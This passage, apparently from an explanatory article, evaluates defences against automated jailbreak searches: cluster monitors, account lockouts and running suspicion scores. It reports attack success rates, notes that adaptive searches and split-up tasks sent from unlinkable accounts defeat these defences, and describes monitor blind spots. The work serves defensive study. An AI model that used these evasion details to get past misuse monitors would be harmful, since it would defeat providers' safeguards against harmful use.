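5. If the second model finds an attack, the cluster stays blocked, and the system refuses every later request that lands in it. If not, the model looks again when the cluster has 11 members, then 23, then 47, and so on.

Because the gaps roughly double, even popular subjects need few reviews. A cluster that grew to a million different requests would need only 18. In each review, the second model reads at most eight requests, starting with any that the query classifier blocked.

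The table compares this design with HOTP's lockout.

| | HOTP's lockout | Cluster monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Wrong codes | Different requests with similar meanings, flagged or not |
| What the count belongs to | One device | One subject |
| What happens at the limit | The server locks the account | A second model decides whether to block the cluster |
| Who loses access | The owner of the device | Everyone who asks something similar |
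| How access returns | The owner goes through a recovery procedure | The tested design has no way back |

Counting unflagged requests closes a gap in the account-based rule, because a searcher also learns from inputs that pass the filter. Changing accounts no longer helps the searcher either, because the next query falls in the same blocked cluster. The provider can block the subject under attack and leave the rest of the service running, which is as close as a shared filter comes to keeping the count on Alice's device.

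But five similar requests are usually innocent, so the cluster monitor can't lock automatically as a HOTP server does and depends on the second model's judgement.

### What the November 2026 test found

Sabolić and colleagues used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, on subjects such as phishing, weapons and defamation. Most were hard for an automated search. This favours the defender, because a longer search produces a larger number of similar queries to notice. Only one of the 35 concerned chemical or biological harm, so we can't infer much about that field.

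The team ran two searches, AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the older PAIR. They also tried a simpler method that made independent attempts and ignored earlier verdicts. The table shows the share of the 35 requests that each method got past the defence.

| Search | Most queries allowed per request | Query classifier alone | With the cluster monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
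| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Independent attempts | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

For the AISI search, the second model blocked the clusters within a few queries.

The sample is small. The 9% is three requests out of 35, and seeing none is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. The query classifier was a general-purpose model following written instructions, and independent attempts alone beat it on 60% of the requests. A company's specially trained classifier should be harder to beat, so clustering might add less to it. "Success" here means only that the filter let the request through, and the team didn't check whether an AI model would have answered it.

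Tuning the attack and tuning the defence both made a large difference. Better settings raised PAIR's success rate against the monitor to about 26%, and ten times as many queries raised it to 49%. Better instructions for the query classifier then cut the improved search's success rate to 0% on 15 of the requests, without more false positives.

The full system blocked honest users at a high rate. It blocked 3.5% of real prompts from public chat collections, while the query classifier alone blocked 0.35%. The team had already removed every prompt that wasn't clearly harmless, so they expect the rate to be higher in a real service.

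If blocks fell at random, about half of all 20-request sessions would contain at least one, compared with 7% for the query classifier alone. In practice, the blocks would be concentrated among people whose subject falls in a blocked cluster. They would be refused repeatedly, while most other people would notice nothing.

A provider should therefore not count these refusals towards an account lockout. An honest user who sends 20 requests a day would get about 21 such refusals a month on average, enough to reach the limit of 20 flags that worked well earlier.

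Searches adapted to the defence succeeded again, in up to 100% of cases, as had happened with image classifiers, but this time the same study reported both the defence and its failure. An attacker can also make a defence of this kind block a harmless topic. This resembles entering ten wrong codes to lock Alice out, except that it locks out everyone interested in the topic. A provider could limit the damage by letting blocks expire or by having a person review any block that affects many established customers.

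The success rates also come from runs that included no traffic from honest users. In Brown and colleagues' tests on split-up cyberattacks, monitors caught fewer attacks when a larger share of the conversations was harmless. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while interrupting 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 75% while interrupting a similar share. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 66% and the one without memory caught 55%, each while interrupting about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than that on a real service.

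### Using both counts together

Sabolić and colleagues gave the defender a stream of requests without account information, so they didn't test what happens when a provider counts attempts by both account and resemblance.

The two counts should work better together. A search that avoids forming a recognisable cluster still has to get past the query classifier, and each flag would be recorded against the account that sent the query. Account information would also help the second model, since five similar requests from accounts opened that morning are more suspicious than five from long-standing customers.

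Some evidence suggests that resemblance can link accounts in practice. Brown and colleagues had six testers attack their monitor for two months under 1,159 user IDs, and the testers kept reusing variants of the same attempt under new IDs. The team had built the monitor to catch split-up tasks, but it also got better at flagging ordinary jailbreak attempts as related activity built up across sessions.

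However, resemblance can't replace account controls. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful tasks that an attacker splits into permissible requests and sends from accounts the provider can't connect. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of such a task. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. The provider sees the same requests in both cases, so no rule based only on those requests can treat the two cases differently.

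If attackers can't retry, account history may still help the provider. When honest users mostly ask from accounts with a recognisable history and attackers use fresh ones, being stricter with new accounts stops attacks while wrongly refusing few honest requests. But Sun and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from the verdicts. For any fixed, low rate of wrongly refused requests, the chance of a successful attack then approaches certainty as the number of retries grows.

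They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks. None stopped the attacks without wrongly blocking more than 1% of honest requests for the information the attacker sought or more than 0.5% of unrelated honest requests. The remedies they suggest include linking identities reliably and making new ones cost something.

A search for a jailbreak is easier to recognise than a split-up task, because its queries tend to look alike and many of them are flagged. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep raising the price of accounts after adding a cluster monitor.

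### Running suspicion scores

Counting flags ignores requests that score just below the classifier's threshold, however often the user sends similar ones. A running suspicion score adds up these weaker signals.

*SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method. Suppose a monitor gives every message a score from 0 to 10, and ordinary messages average 2. After each message, the monitor adds the score to a running total and subtracts 2, with a minimum total of zero. Ordinary conversation keeps the total near zero. Messages that score 4 add two points each, so with an alarm set at 10, the fifth one triggers it, even if none of them would have been flagged alone.

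This also clears the record more gradually than NIST's reset for login codes, because a message that scores 0 takes two points off the total instead of resetting it to zero. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a score that harmless messages can't erase. It starts with the score of the most suspicious message so far, then adds to it based on the share of messages that contain warning signs and the variety of those signs.

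CUSUM detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but only if the scores rise during an attack. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested it on 6,000 four-message conversations in which harmful requests were spread over several turns. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful jailbreaks. The individual messages looked too ordinary to push the total up, and the total had only four messages over which to grow. CUSUM should detect an automated search much more easily, because the total will climb almost immediately if the classifier flags half of the queries.

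A new account still starts at zero, so the score works better against a search if the provider attaches it to a cluster. Brown and colleagues add up the highest suspicion scores in each cluster and use the second model when the sum passes a threshold. In the version that Sabolić and colleagues tested, cluster size alone triggers the review.

Heavy users can also score close to the alarm threshold. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a score meant to catch people copying a model through its answers, with the alarm set at 0.6. Among simulated honest users, those who asked rapid questions as if revising for an exam came closest, and 95% of them scored 0.57 or less. None set off the alarm, but real students may be less predictable than simulated ones.

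Timing is another difficulty. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 conversations between users and AI agents. On split-up tasks, their best set-ups scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising the first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A late alarm may come after data has been stolen, and an early one interrupts work before there is anything harmful to see. Timing matters less against a jailbreak search, since any alarm before the search succeeds is in time.

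### What the provider has to keep

To compare requests, the provider has to keep some record of everyone's traffic, but the storage is cheap. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes for a million pictures, so a service with ten million queries a day would need about 20 gigabytes before each daily reset. Chen and colleagues estimated that a customer who sent pictures at the maximum rate all month would cost the provider 14 cents in storage.

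A monitor for text also has to convert every request into a vector, compare it with each cluster's centre and sometimes wait for the second model. Brown and colleagues report that this adds very little delay for about 99% of requests, and that the stored data grows in proportion to the number of clusters. Sabolić and colleagues report lower success rates but didn't measure running costs.

Privacy is harder to protect with a cluster monitor than with Blacklight. Blacklight can work with hashes because it only checks whether two pictures share many segments. The cluster monitor's second model has to read requests from different people side by side, so the system keeps up to 256 of them per cluster. Someone who asks about an illness or a legal problem may not want that request kept for comparison with strangers' questions.

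Comparing summaries can reduce the exposure. Sabolić and colleagues built a second defence in which a small model writes a neutral summary of each request, and the models that judge the clusters read only those summaries. This defence also held the unmodified AISI search to 0%. A summary can leave out names and other details, but it still records what the person wanted to know.

Keeping data for a shorter time also helps protect users' privacy, but it weakens security. If Blacklight emptied its store once a month instead of once a day, the three-year wait would become about 90 years, but the provider would hold 30 times as much information about its users.

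Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their content. For these customers, OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards block individual suspicious requests in addition to the usual suspensions for repeated suspicious activity. A provider can count suspicious requests without keeping their text, but it can't run a cluster monitor without the text or at least a summary.

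The provider could still convert such a customer's request into a vector, check it against blocked clusters, and then delete it. That would stop the customer from repeating a search the provider had caught elsewhere. But a new search sent entirely through such accounts would leave no requests to group, so no cluster would reach the five members that trigger a review.
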